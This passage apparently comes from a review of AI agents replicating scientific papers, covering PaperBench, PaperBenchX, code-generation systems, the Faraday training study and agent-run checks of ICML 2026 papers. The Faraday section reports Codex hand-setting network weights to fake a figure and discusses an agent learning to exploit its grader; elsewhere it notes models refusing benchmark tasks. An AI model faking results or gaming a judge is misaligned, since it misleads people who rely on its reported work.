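| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 20 | Full | BasicAgent | 12 hours | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 20 | Full | BasicAgent | 12 hours | o3-mini | 13.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 20 | Full | IterativeAgent | 12 hours | o3-mini | 16.1% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 20 | Full | IterativeAgent | 12 hours | o3-mini | 24.4% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 20 | Full | IterativeAgent | 36 hours | o3-mini | 26.0% |
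| o1 | April 2025 | 20 | Code-Dev | IterativeAgent | Not stated | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | Full | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 10 | Full | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 34% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 10 | Full | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 10 | Full | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About 39% |
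| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 10 | Full | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Above 40% |

The "Full" label for the PaperBench-10 rows is an inference from OpenAI's description of the test, which includes running the experiments.

OpenAI did not treat scores of about 40% as a sign of dangerous capability. It concluded from its self-improvement tests as a whole that neither GPT-5.2 model matched a capable mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 40% on PaperBench-10, solved only 8% of a set of problems that had each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day.

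### Which scores can be compared

The April 2025 scores can be compared where the scaffold and time limit match. The o1 rows show how changing the scaffold or the time limit affects the score. The Code-Dev score comes from a different test, in which nobody ran the code.

The PaperBench-10 scores are roughly comparable, but OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex with "Extra High" reasoning effort, which lets a model generate more text before it acts. It ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking at the lower "high" setting. Part of the coding models' lead may come from the extra effort.

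With only ten papers, a 10-point change on one paper moves the average by one point, so the gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking and Codex-Max is too small to show a real difference. The rise from 24% to 40% is much less likely to be due to chance, because it requires an average gain of 16 points per paper.

Scores on the 20 papers and on the subset should not go on the same trend line. GPT-5's 24% is almost the same as o1's 24.4% from four months earlier, probably because the tests differ in difficulty rather than because OpenAI made no progress in replication between the two models. The April agents could browse the web, and the later tests may also have used a different scaffold, time limit or judge. OpenAI's cards give no o1 score on the subset that would connect the two series.

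### Have agents passed the human score?

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came within 1.4 points of the human score of 41.4%, and GPT-5.2-Codex may have exceeded it, but neither result shows that an agent has beaten humans on equal terms. The agents were scored on ten papers and the humans on three, and a difference in difficulty between the two sets could account for several points in either direction. The human score also comes from the best of three attempts, while OpenAI reports single-attempt scores for models.

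A fair test would run a current agent three times on the same three papers, continue the best attempt, and have one judge grade both the agent's work and the saved human submissions. The testers would also have to decide how much time to allow. A 48-hour limit would affect agents and people differently, because an agent can write code much faster than a person but has to wait just as long for the same experiments to finish.

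The newest models in the table date from December 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably beat the human score of 41.4% on those papers. Such a result would be less informative now than in 2025, because contamination is more likely. Browsing did not help ChatGPT agent, which suggests that access to the papers' code was of little use to that model, but a later model might make better use of what it has memorized. The human score records the progress of a few people after 48 hours and is not a limit on what people can do.

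### PaperBenchX

*PAPERBENCHX*, from October 2026, tests much newer models but includes hardly any machine learning. Of its 12 research areas, five concern optics, three concern radio-frequency devices such as antennas, and the other four are computational chemistry, computational materials science, computational biology, and robotics. Its scores therefore measure whether agents can reproduce computational experiments in general, and are only indirect evidence of whether they can replicate machine learning papers.

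In each of the 93 tasks, the agent must reproduce one key experiment from a paper, whereas PaperBench requires all the main ones. The agent gets the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the specialist software it needs, such as a simulator of electromagnetic fields. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. The evaluators then delete the agent's results, rerun its script without internet access, and grade only what the script produces. GPT-5.6 Sol does most of the grading against a hidden rubric, and ordinary programs check details such as units and numerical tolerances.

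Before the team accepted a task, an expert had to complete the experiment with the same software and computing limits. This makes impossible tasks a much less likely explanation for low scores than in PaperBench or RECLAIM.

| Model | Scaffold | Average rubric score | Tasks fully reproduced (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 58.2% | 12 |
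| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 55.1% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 52.5% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 49.2% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Code | 46.8% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code | 45.5% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 40.8% | 7 |
| HY3 | Claude Code | 27.5% | 2 |

The two Fable scores include results from Opus 5, which attempted the 11 tasks that Fable 5.1 refused and the 13 that Fable 5 refused.

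A task counts as fully reproduced only if the agent scores above 90%. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of 93 tasks, which gives the widely reported figure of 13.98%. The median task has 38 criteria. If these had equal weight and the judge either passed or failed each one, an agent could miss at most three and still fully reproduce the task. An agent with an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would then succeed about 4% of the time.

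The ten agents together produced 80 full reproductions, all on 22 of the 93 tasks.

Agents did better at setting up and running simulations than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On average they earned 63% of the credit for building the model, 62% for running it and 43% for validating the result. Even when an agent earned at least 80% for both building and running, it fully reproduced the task only 17% of the time.

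*复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！* (Huang, 2026), a Chinese news article about the benchmark, describes GPT-6 Astra's attempt to reproduce a design for eight antennas inside a phone. Both simulations converged, and several measurements agreed with the paper. But the design failed the main performance checks because the agent had written one important dimension into a settings file without applying it to the simulated antenna. In another antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected the direction of a connection after its last complete run but never reran the whole workflow. It also left out a square in a formula. It scored 13.2% overall and zero for validation.

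### Twelve complete replications of four papers

Hans and Bilionis report far better results in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. The agent made three separate attempts to replicate each of four papers that use machine learning to solve or discover the equations governing physical systems. It did not have the original authors' code. All twelve attempts finished, and together they matched all 158 results that the agent had set out to reproduce.

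The agent worked with a set of instructions and checking programs called Paper-replication:

1. The agent reads the paper's source files and lists the claims to reproduce. Each becomes a target result.
2. For each target, it writes down how it will judge a match before it looks at its own result. The rule can be a numerical tolerance, or a requirement such as finding an equation with the same terms.
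3. It works on one target at a time and records its assumptions about anything the paper leaves out.
4. A recorder saves the command, the output and any errors from each run, including failed ones. Another record links each result to the code, settings and random seed behind it.
5. The programs check these records and reject any output file that is identical to a figure supplied with the paper.
6. The replication is complete only when every target has matched and appears in a final report.

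If the agent stopped too soon, it received one of up to ten prepared prompts to reopen its files and continue. These prompts address the early stopping that held back most models in 2025. But all twelve attempts used the full workflow, so they don't show how well the agent would have done without it.

The perfect score depends on standards the agent set for itself. The programs can check that the agent made the comparison it promised, but not that the tolerance was strict enough or that the targets covered everything important. Hans and Bilionis found that attempts at the same paper differed in their number of targets, their closeness to the published numbers and their rules for accepting a match. They acknowledge that an accepted target can leave out part of the paper's claim. Their result is good evidence that an agent can finish and document a long replication, but weak evidence about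 how often an independent grader would agree that the replication succeeded.

### Why high and low figures coexist

The criterion for success appears to affect scores the most. GPT-6 Astra's submissions on PaperBenchX earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced 14% of the tasks. Counting only full reproductions can also hide differences between agents. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced seven tasks, although Opus 5's average score was almost 12 points higher. Hans and Bilionis's agent could choose its own criterion, which makes a high success rate much easier to reach.

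The choice of papers affects scores almost as much. The ten agents averaged 84% on PaperBenchX papers in computational materials science and 34% on those about radio-frequency filters, using the same models and rules. Hans and Bilionis's agent may also have done better because it worked mostly on well-known methods. Rerunning code that someone has already checked is easier still, and the best agents now do it almost perfectly on CORE-Bench.

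Low scores can also come from weaker models. RECLAIM's best agent scored 15% on papers without code, but no Claude or GPT models attempted them. PaperBenchX gives a rough idea of how much better those models might do. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of its tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fully reproduced seven. An earlier version of that DeepSeek model was RECLAIM's best agent overall, so the strongest models might do considerably better on RECLAIM, though the ratio between the two models' results in antennas and optics may not hold for machine learning.

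A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it well. Tripling o1's time added less than two points, while a scaffold that kept it from stopping early added eleven. On PaperBenchX, agents that took more turns (rounds of acting and reading the result) did not generally score higher. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly the same, though Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns and Astra 349. Turns in Claude Code and Codex may not be equivalent, but the pattern also appears within Claude Code, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 turns and scored almost 13 points less than Fable 5.1. On one antenna task, Fable 5 earned slightly more credit in 159 turns than Astra did in 464.

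A shared task, a contest in which several teams work on the same problem, can remove some of these differences by giving every team the same papers and grading. The 2026 conference on Natural Language Processing and Chinese Computing (NLPCC) held one on using agents to reproduce experiments from scientific papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite its overview as related work.

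## Systems that turn papers into working code

Several teams have built systems to turn papers into code. Between April 2025 and August 2026, they raised the best score on PaperBench Code-Dev, the version of the benchmark that grades code without running it, from 43% to 74%. They have published far fewer results from running the code their systems write.

### PaperCoder

In *Paper2Code* (2025), Seo, Baek and colleagues introduced PaperCoder, which gives a language model a series of small writing tasks instead of asking for a whole repository at once. For the invented paper on wrong labels, it would work like this:

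1. In the planning stage, the model lists what to build, such as the label corruption, the network and the new weighting method. It designs a set of files, decides the order in which to write them, and puts settings such as the 40% of wrong labels in a configuration file.
2. In the analysis stage, it describes what each file must do. One description would explain how to count the changes in the network's predictions.
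3. In the coding stage, it writes the files in the planned order. Each time, it sees the paper, the plan, the analysis and the files it has already written.

The order in which a system writes the code files affects the quality of the code. When Seo and colleagues added the stages of their system one at a time, the stage that designs the files lowered the code's rating from 3.40 to 3.13 out of 5. Adding the stage that sets the order of writing then raised it to 3.60.

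With o3-mini, PaperCoder scored 45.1% on Code-Dev, compared with 16.4% for IterativeAgent. Seo and colleagues also asked authors to rank the code that several systems had written from the authors' own papers, and 22 of 25 ranked PaperCoder's first.

A language model given only the paper and the code scored PaperCoder's code at about 4.7 out of 5 across 90 papers, and the papers' original code at 4.8. The original repositories had 122 functions on average, while PaperCoder's had 35. Some of the extra functions may be unrelated to the papers, but the similar scores suggest that the model was poor at detecting missing code.

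PaperCoder doesn't run the code it writes. When Seo and colleagues debugged five of its repositories by hand, they had to change only 0.81% of the lines, although a single wrong line can stop a program. Four of the five then reproduced at least some of the paper's results. On ten PaperBench papers graded with the full rubric, PaperCoder scored 28.5% after a language model had fixed the crashes, compared with 11.2% for IterativeAgent. PaperCoder's planning therefore also helped when the experiments were run, though it still missed most of the credit.

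### AutoReproduce

*AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a paper's missing details in the work it cites, an idea that PaperRepro later developed. The system picks three cited papers, favouring those whose methods are baselines in the paper being replicated, and keeps the relevant parts of their code as examples. It then writes the program in stages, runs each stage on a small batch of data and repairs any errors.

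The team tested it on 13 papers after running a cleaned-up version of each paper's official code to get a reference result. With o3-mini as the model in both systems, the results were:

| Measure | PaperCoder | AutoReproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score when it sees the paper and the code | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Judge's score when it compares the code with the reference code | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| Share of programs that ran | 18% | 92% |
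| Average gap from the reference result | 89% | 24% |

The judge that read only the paper and the code rated the two systems almost equally, although PaperCoder's programs usually crashed and AutoReproduce's usually ran. A crash counts as a gap of 100%, which explains most of the difference in the last row. Among programs that ran, the average gap works out at roughly 40% for PaperCoder and 18% for AutoReproduce, so even working code often failed to match the paper's result. The comparison favours AutoReproduce because PaperCoder had no chance to debug its code.

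In a test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhao and colleagues also removed debugging and refinement from their system. The score from a judge given both the paper and the reference code fell only slightly, from 70.0 to 68.3, but the gap in results rose from 32% to 89%. For Code-Dev, which gives no credit for running the code, they turned debugging off, and the system scored 48.5%.

### DeepCode and ReproAgent

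A repository can outgrow the amount of text that a model can use well. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by storing a short summary of each finished file, covering its purpose, the functions that other files can call, and its dependencies. The model writes the next file from a plan and the relevant summaries. On three papers, the system scored between 70% and 92% with this memory, compared with between 33% and 43% when it dropped the oldest messages instead.

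*ReproAgent* describes a system that uses a "contract", a list of everything the paper being replicated requires the code to do. An entry might record the formula for a penalty term, the passage it comes from, its default coefficient of 10,000 and the kind of file it belongs in. The system assigns each requirement to a file and attaches examples from related repositories. It then checks the finished code against the list and sends failures back for repair. With Gemini 3 Flash, removing the list lowered the Code-Dev score by 14 points, and removing the examples lowered it by 18.

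| System | Model | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | o3-mini | 45.1% |
| AutoReproduce | o3-mini | 48.5% |
| PaperCoder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% |
| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% |
| ReproAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% |
| ReproAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% |

DeepCode and ReproAgent are effectively tied. Each did better on ten of the 20 papers, and ReproAgent attempted each paper only once.

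Much of their lead over PaperCoder may come from the newer model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepCode scored between 48% and 57% on three papers, close to PaperCoder's average with the same model. The design also matters. On five papers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode averaged 85% and Claude Code 59%.

DeepCode also scored 75.9% on three papers for which the best human attempts scored 72.4%. The human score apparently covers only code, since the same group scored 41.4% on the full benchmark. The judge therefore found slightly more of the required code in DeepCode's repositories than in the human ones, but the scores don't show that DeepCode reproduced more results.

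DeepCode and ReproAgent both run their programs to find errors, but Code-Dev does not measure whether this works. DeepCode's final checking stage raised scores by only 3.7% to 6.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the code was already sound before that stage. Another explanation is that repairs that make code run earn little credit from a judge that never runs it.

### Whether the code means what the paper says

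On SA-Bench, which checks code claim by claim, PaperCoder had the highest average score of the three scaffolds that Hu and colleagues tested, but that average was only 0.249 out of 1. Its score ranged from about 0.20 with GPT-4o to 0.301 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across these tests, judges that only read PaperCoder's code have given it from about 20% to over 90% of the available marks. The tests differed in the strictness of their requirements as well as in their models and papers, so a score on one does little to predict a score on another.

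PaperCoder's stages helped weak models most. They added 0.116 to GPT-4o's score and 0.029 to Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 0.027. OpenHands, a scaffold that lets the model run its code and react to errors, added at most 0.014 to the score of every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hu and colleagues argue that error messages reveal crashes but not a wrong algorithm that runs without errors.

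Of the claims that scored zero, about 41% had code that used the right names but did something else, and 16% had only a placeholder. These shares are rough because the team sorted the judge's explanations by keyword. Hu and colleagues recommend systems that check code against the paper's specifications, as ReproAgent does. The two papers share several authors, but SA-Bench did not test ReproAgent, so its results are not yet evidence that the contract solves the problem.

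### Replica, a set of tasks for training

The systems above leave the language model unchanged. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues instead trained a model on replication itself. They built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a results figure and a program deleted it from the paper. The agent has to run an experiment and redraw the figure.

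Replica runs with a 60-minute limit, internet access and one seventh of an H200 GPU. Few modern experiments fit within those limits, so the task is to run the most faithful smaller version. RECLAIM forbids such reductions, whereas in Replica a judge decides whether the smaller experiment still tests the claim.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and actions and compare its figure with the original. It scores five things from 0 to 1: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment follows the paper, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent acted honestly. Each counts for a fifth of the total score.

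### How Faraday learned to direct a coding agent

Faraday is an agent trained from Qwen3.6-27B. It can hand programming work to Codex, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday decides what to try and uses the results to choose the next step.

The team trained it by reinforcement learning on 242 tasks from machine learning papers. At each step, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The judge graded every attempt, and training made the actions in an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

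advantage = score of this attempt − average score of the other seven

An attempt that scored 0.7 when the others averaged 0.5 had an advantage of +0.2. In the later stages, the judge also estimated how much each turn had contributed. A turn with a weight of 1.5 would count as +0.3, and a less useful turn would count as less than +0.2. When the team removed these weights late in training, Faraday's scores collapsed after about 50 steps.

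One task shows what the outer agent contributes. In the original paper, a small network learned to produce a regular rhythm. In Faraday's attempt, training failed at first, and Codex began setting the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. In another task, on an agent that learns skills in a game, Faraday ran the learning phase, whereas Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills. These examples are not typical, because Falck and colleagues picked them from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads.

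### Faraday's results

The 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting, which Faraday had not trained on. Its average score on these tasks was 6% higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 in Codex. It beat both on 60% of them. It beat both on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

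Having two models instead of one does not explain the lead, because the same Qwen model with the same access to Codex was the weakest agent in the comparison before training. Better instructions don't seem to be enough either, since Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompt for Codex 24 times using the judge's feedback, with no meaningful gain.

Faraday's score breakdown on the training tasks is less favorable than the examples. It scored highest on the depth of its experiments, support for the claim and resemblance to the figure, but only matched Claude on following the paper's method and on honesty.

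The main weakness in this evidence is the judge. GPT-5.5 was the judge, one of the systems Faraday was compared with, and the model that wrote Faraday's code. A bias towards its own code could have helped Faraday against Claude, though it would hardly explain Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 itself. The larger problem is that Faraday was trained on grades from the same kind of judge. Its 659 training steps included about 53,000 graded attempts, from which it could learn what this kind of judge scores highly.

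### What the human rankings show

In two separate studies, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Neither study measures whether people prefer Faraday on average.

In the first, 19 people made 76 rankings of six attempts each, on ten tasks where the rubric judge disagreed with a simpler judge that used one prompt for everything. When the two judges ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, the people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

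The team also measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is +1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge with people | 0.15 | about 58% |

The last column can be calculated from τ if there are no ties. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tasks, since the team chose these for being disputed. Even so, the judge was far more consistent with itself than with people.

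The second study has 41 rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday with one by Claude and one by GPT-5.5. The team used only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of the 41 (71%), while random ranking would put it first about a third of the time. This is good evidence that the judge was usually right when it scored Faraday clearly higher. The study did not test cases where the judge scored a rival higher or gave similar scores, and the average leads of 6% and 8% depend on those cases too.

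### What a score means after training on replication

A replication score is a better sign of wider research ability when the agent has not practised for the test. Because Faraday has practised, its score also reflects what it learned about one-hour experiments, missing figures and this judge.

Some of that learning evidently transfers, because Faraday led in sciences it had never trained on. Falck and colleagues also gave it eight experiments at full size, with up to eight hours and eight GPUs, and it beat Claude on five. It beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks altered with a new dataset or a new claim. But the same kind of judge graded both sets, and the team had not checked its grades against human grades on either.

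Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards gives an agent a less fixed target to exploit than an automatic test does. The rankings give reason to doubt this, because a judge whose rankings match each other much more closely than they match people's has stable preferences that an agent can learn to satisfy through training. A fairer test would use a grader that played no part in the training and would rerun the code to check the results, as the full PaperBench does.

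If Faraday's lead holds up under such a test, a developer who tests a model only in its standard scaffold may underestimate what the model can do once someone trains another model to direct it. GPT-5.5 wrote the code both alone and under Faraday's direction, and it scored higher under direction.

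## Agents as reproducibility checkers

Researchers who use replication benchmarks to test agents assume that the papers are right. Researchers have also begun to use agents to check papers. If an agent then fails to reproduce a result, the paper may be wrong, or the result may be sound and the agent unable to reproduce it, which is still common.

### How much a failure reveals about a paper

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers report a main result that is wrong. An agent attempts all 1,000 and fails on 95% of the faulty papers, which is 190. The meaning of a failure then depends on how often the agent also fails on the 800 sound papers:

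| Failure rate on sound papers | Failures on sound papers | Failures on faulty papers | Chance that a failure points to a faulty paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 | 190 | 89% |
| 24% | 192 | 190 | 50% |
| 85% | 680 | 190 | 22% |

These failure rates are close to those in earlier tests. Several agents fail on about 3% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents with the original code failed on 24% of results that people had already matched. RECLAIM's best agent failed on 85% of the papers without code, though some of those papers may be faulty. At an 85% failure rate, a failure is very weak evidence of a faulty paper, because it raises the chance that the paper is faulty only from 20% to 22%.

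A success is more informative than a failure. Even the agent that fails on 85% of sound papers reproduces 120 of them and only 10 of the faulty ones, so 92% of its successes are on sound papers. This assumes that someone has already removed fabricated results.

Repeating an attempt helps if the failures have different causes. With a 24% failure rate and independent attempts, two failures in a row would raise the chance that the paper is faulty from 50% to 80%. But if the paper leaves out a necessary detail, every agent may fail for the same reason.

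An agent's own confidence is little help in judging whether its answers are correct. Nadgir and colleagues asked five GPT models in Codex CLI how sure they were of their CORE-Bench v1.1 answers. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none seemed better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions

The largest attempt so far to check papers with agents ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited anyone to have a coding agent check a paper accepted at ICML 2026. Participants published a logbook of each attempt, with the commands, results and files for each claim.

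Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The logbooks cover 35,908 claims, or about five per logbook, so the total probably counts a claim more than once if several participants tested it.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
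| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

The 23% is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong, because participants chose which papers to test. Teams also disagreed about nearly half of the papers in the 23% if it includes the 242 with conflicting results, as the word "contested" suggests. Many other attempts were inconclusive because the authors had not released something necessary or because the participant tested the claim only on a small scale.

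Some of the faults were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens (filler that makes texts the same length). In other cases, short experiments had missed counterexamples that appear only later in a run. The organisers overturned some alleged falsifications when they rechecked them. Several authors they contacted confirmed the findings and began corrections.

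### What the verdicts mean

An automated judge gave each claim in a logbook a verdict. Under the rules published by Hugging Face (2026), a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale earned one, and anything else earned nothing. Participants therefore had no incentive to favor reproducing a claim over refuting it, but they did have an incentive to avoid an inconclusive verdict. Hugging Face staff read the leading logbooks before confirming the winners, so points alone did not decide the prizes.

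The rules were looser than RECLAIM's in that participants could replace a commercial model with an open model of a similar class and still earn full credit, unless the commercial model was itself the paper's contribution. Success with the substitute suggests that the finding extends beyond the original model, but failure is harder to interpret because the claim may be true only of the original.

One commenter rebuilt the leaderboard from public records in a reply to ProCreations, the second-place participant. The commenter found that GLM-5.2, the model that judged every logbook, had marked 405 claims across 240 papers as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. It had marked 267 of ProCreations' claims as falsified, but for 142 of those, it had marked a claim with exactly the same wording as verified for another participant.

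In one of these conflicts, a mathematical statement covered values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 itself, with 60 settings of a second parameter, and found that the statement failed there. Another participant tested four smaller values, found that it held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion. The commenter pointed out that the judge's verdict assesses the logbook rather than the paper.

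A "falsified" claim can also contain an error far less serious than a false theorem. ProCreations, in *Falsification logbook*, rejected all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning with a few seconds of arithmetic, without running a model. One claim said performance drops by 45%, but the paper's own data give 35%. In *Reproduction logbook*, the same participant rejected a claim that certain training rewards both reduce cheating and improve reasoning, because the rewards reduced cheating but did not improve reasoning. Participants worked from claims extracted from the papers, so some of the errors may also be in the extracted wording.

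The points also encouraged volume. The winner on points had 363 logbooks, or 19 for each day of the challenge, and few people could check papers closely at that pace. The top two participants together produced about a tenth of all logbooks.

### A logbook that tested something else

PipeSD is a method for generating text faster by dividing the work between a nearby device and a cloud server. In one public logbook on the paper, a participant reported an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 answered ten maths problems, twice each, and got 70% right. The participant used this result as toy-scale evidence on four of the paper's six claims, including one that PipeSD cuts the server's energy use by 14% to 25%. The participant called the results "directionally consistent" with the paper's claim about speed at different network bandwidths.

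The experiment did not use PipeSD or measure energy or bandwidth. The participant described the test openly, so this was not fabrication, but the result is not evidence for or against the paper. In a second logbook, the same participant applied a similar test, with five maths problems, to a paper on detecting deception.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, allows a proxy only when the real experiment is unavailable or infeasible, and requires a clear label. The label discloses the substitution, but the test may still be irrelevant. Anyone who counts logbooks per paper as a sign of scrutiny would first have to exclude those with only irrelevant tests.

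### Finding faults without running the code

Reading a paper and its code takes much less work than repeating the experiments. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find reproducibility problems by reading alone. It uses 7,553 problems that users reported on GitHub when trying to reproduce 1,149 papers from three conferences. The agent gets the paper and a copy of the code that still contains the reported problem. Without internet access and without running anything, it lists the problems a user is likely to meet, and a language model compares the first ten with the real reports.

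A match is exact if the agent found the same problem with the same cause. It is approximate if the agent found something related, such as a different missing file from the same set. On papers from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the results were:

| Model | Reported problems matched exactly | Matched exactly or approximately | Papers with at least one match of either kind | Cost per paper |
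|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 58% | 90% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 54% | 87% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19% | 53% | 89% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 13% | 43% | 82% | $0.22 |

The 90% figure is generous. Without the paper, GPT-5.5's rate of exact matches fell from 25% to 21%, but its rate including approximate matches fell only from 58% to 57%. Most of the approximate matches evidently concern general faults in the code that have little to do with the paper's claims. The agent did best on wrong or incomplete set-ups. It did worse on crashes late in a run and on code that finishes normally but gives the wrong number, the fault that matters most for a paper's conclusions.

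Li and colleagues also report a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. To measure it, they gave agents code in which the authors had fixed a reported problem, and counted how often the agents still reported that problem. The rate doesn't include any other problems the agents invented. Better evidence comes from 89 papers on which GPT-5.5's top finding did not match the only problem that users had reported. The team found concrete support in the files for all 89 findings, but did not run the code to confirm them. Only three findings were about a conflict between the paper's experimental procedure and the code. The others were mostly about poor documentation, missing files and software dependencies.

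Every paper in the set had at least one reported problem, so the test cannot show whether agents can tell a sound repository from a faulty one. Li and colleagues recommend treating the findings as a guide to where people should look.

*SciCoQA* tests whether models can find conflicts between a paper and its code. It contains 92 real conflicts, taken from GitHub reports and published reproduction studies, and 543 that GPT-5 created by altering code. The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real conflicts. Models had the most trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentions, because they had to decide whether the step was part of the method or routine engineering.

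They were more often right about the conflicts they did report. In a close check of 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's findings were correct, but it found only 51% of the known conflicts. Because models miss so many conflicts, a report of none is weak evidence that a paper has none. If 30% of papers contained one serious conflict and a model found 47% of those conflicts with no false alarms, 19% of the papers in which it reported none would still contain one.

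ARA, by Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, needs only the text of the paper. A language model draws the experiment as a graph that leads from the data, through the methods and experiments, to the figures and tables. It rates how fully the paper describes each step, and a program measures how well the steps connect. The final score combines the two:

reproducibility score = √(description score × connection score)

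A paper with 0.9 for description and 0.4 for connection gets 0.6, slightly below the plain average of 0.65, so a good description can't fully make up for poorly connected steps. Riehl and colleagues tested the system on 213 articles from ReScience C, a journal of replication studies, and report 61% accuracy on three sets of human assessments. That accuracy is too low to use the score for a decision about any single paper. The score also measures completeness, not correctness, so a paper that fully describes a mistaken experiment can still score well.

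### People working with agents

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether agents speed up human checkers. Five team members, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, using the released code. Each person attempted ten papers in random order, five alone and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. They had three hours per paper.

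People working alone took 2.11 times as long as people working with an agent. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the time limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after the person had started it, so the experiment mostly compares agents with people. In the other six, people made suggestions, clarified the task or redirected the agent after a mistake.

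The study measured speed but not accuracy. The team could check results only against the published numbers, so a faster session may still have reached a wrong conclusion. The participants also knew what their own study was testing, and they chose papers whose code should run in under 45 minutes. Nadgir and colleagues add that checkers learn how the code and data work when they reproduce a paper by hand, but not when the agent does everything.

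### What conferences could use now

Conferences could already give authors an automated list of likely problems before publication. Checking all 5,355 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 would cost about $6,700, at $1.26 per paper. Authors could quickly add a missing file or correct a setting, and a mistaken warning would take up only a few minutes of their time. Editors could also use agents to rerun released code and have a person examine each failure.

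None of these tools is accurate enough to reject a paper. *SciCoQA* warns against using its models' output as an automatic reason for rejection or as a sign of bad faith. Paper and code often differ for innocent reasons, such as a later update to the code or a simplification in the text.

A wrong public accusation would do far more harm than a mistaken private warning. If a checker wrongly alleged a serious fault in 2% of the ICLR papers, about 107 teams would have to defend sound work, and a student with a single publication could lose a job over the allegation. Corrections may also come too late to help. In the ICML challenge, the judge's verdicts became final at the deadline and stay online, and later edits to a logbook do not change them.

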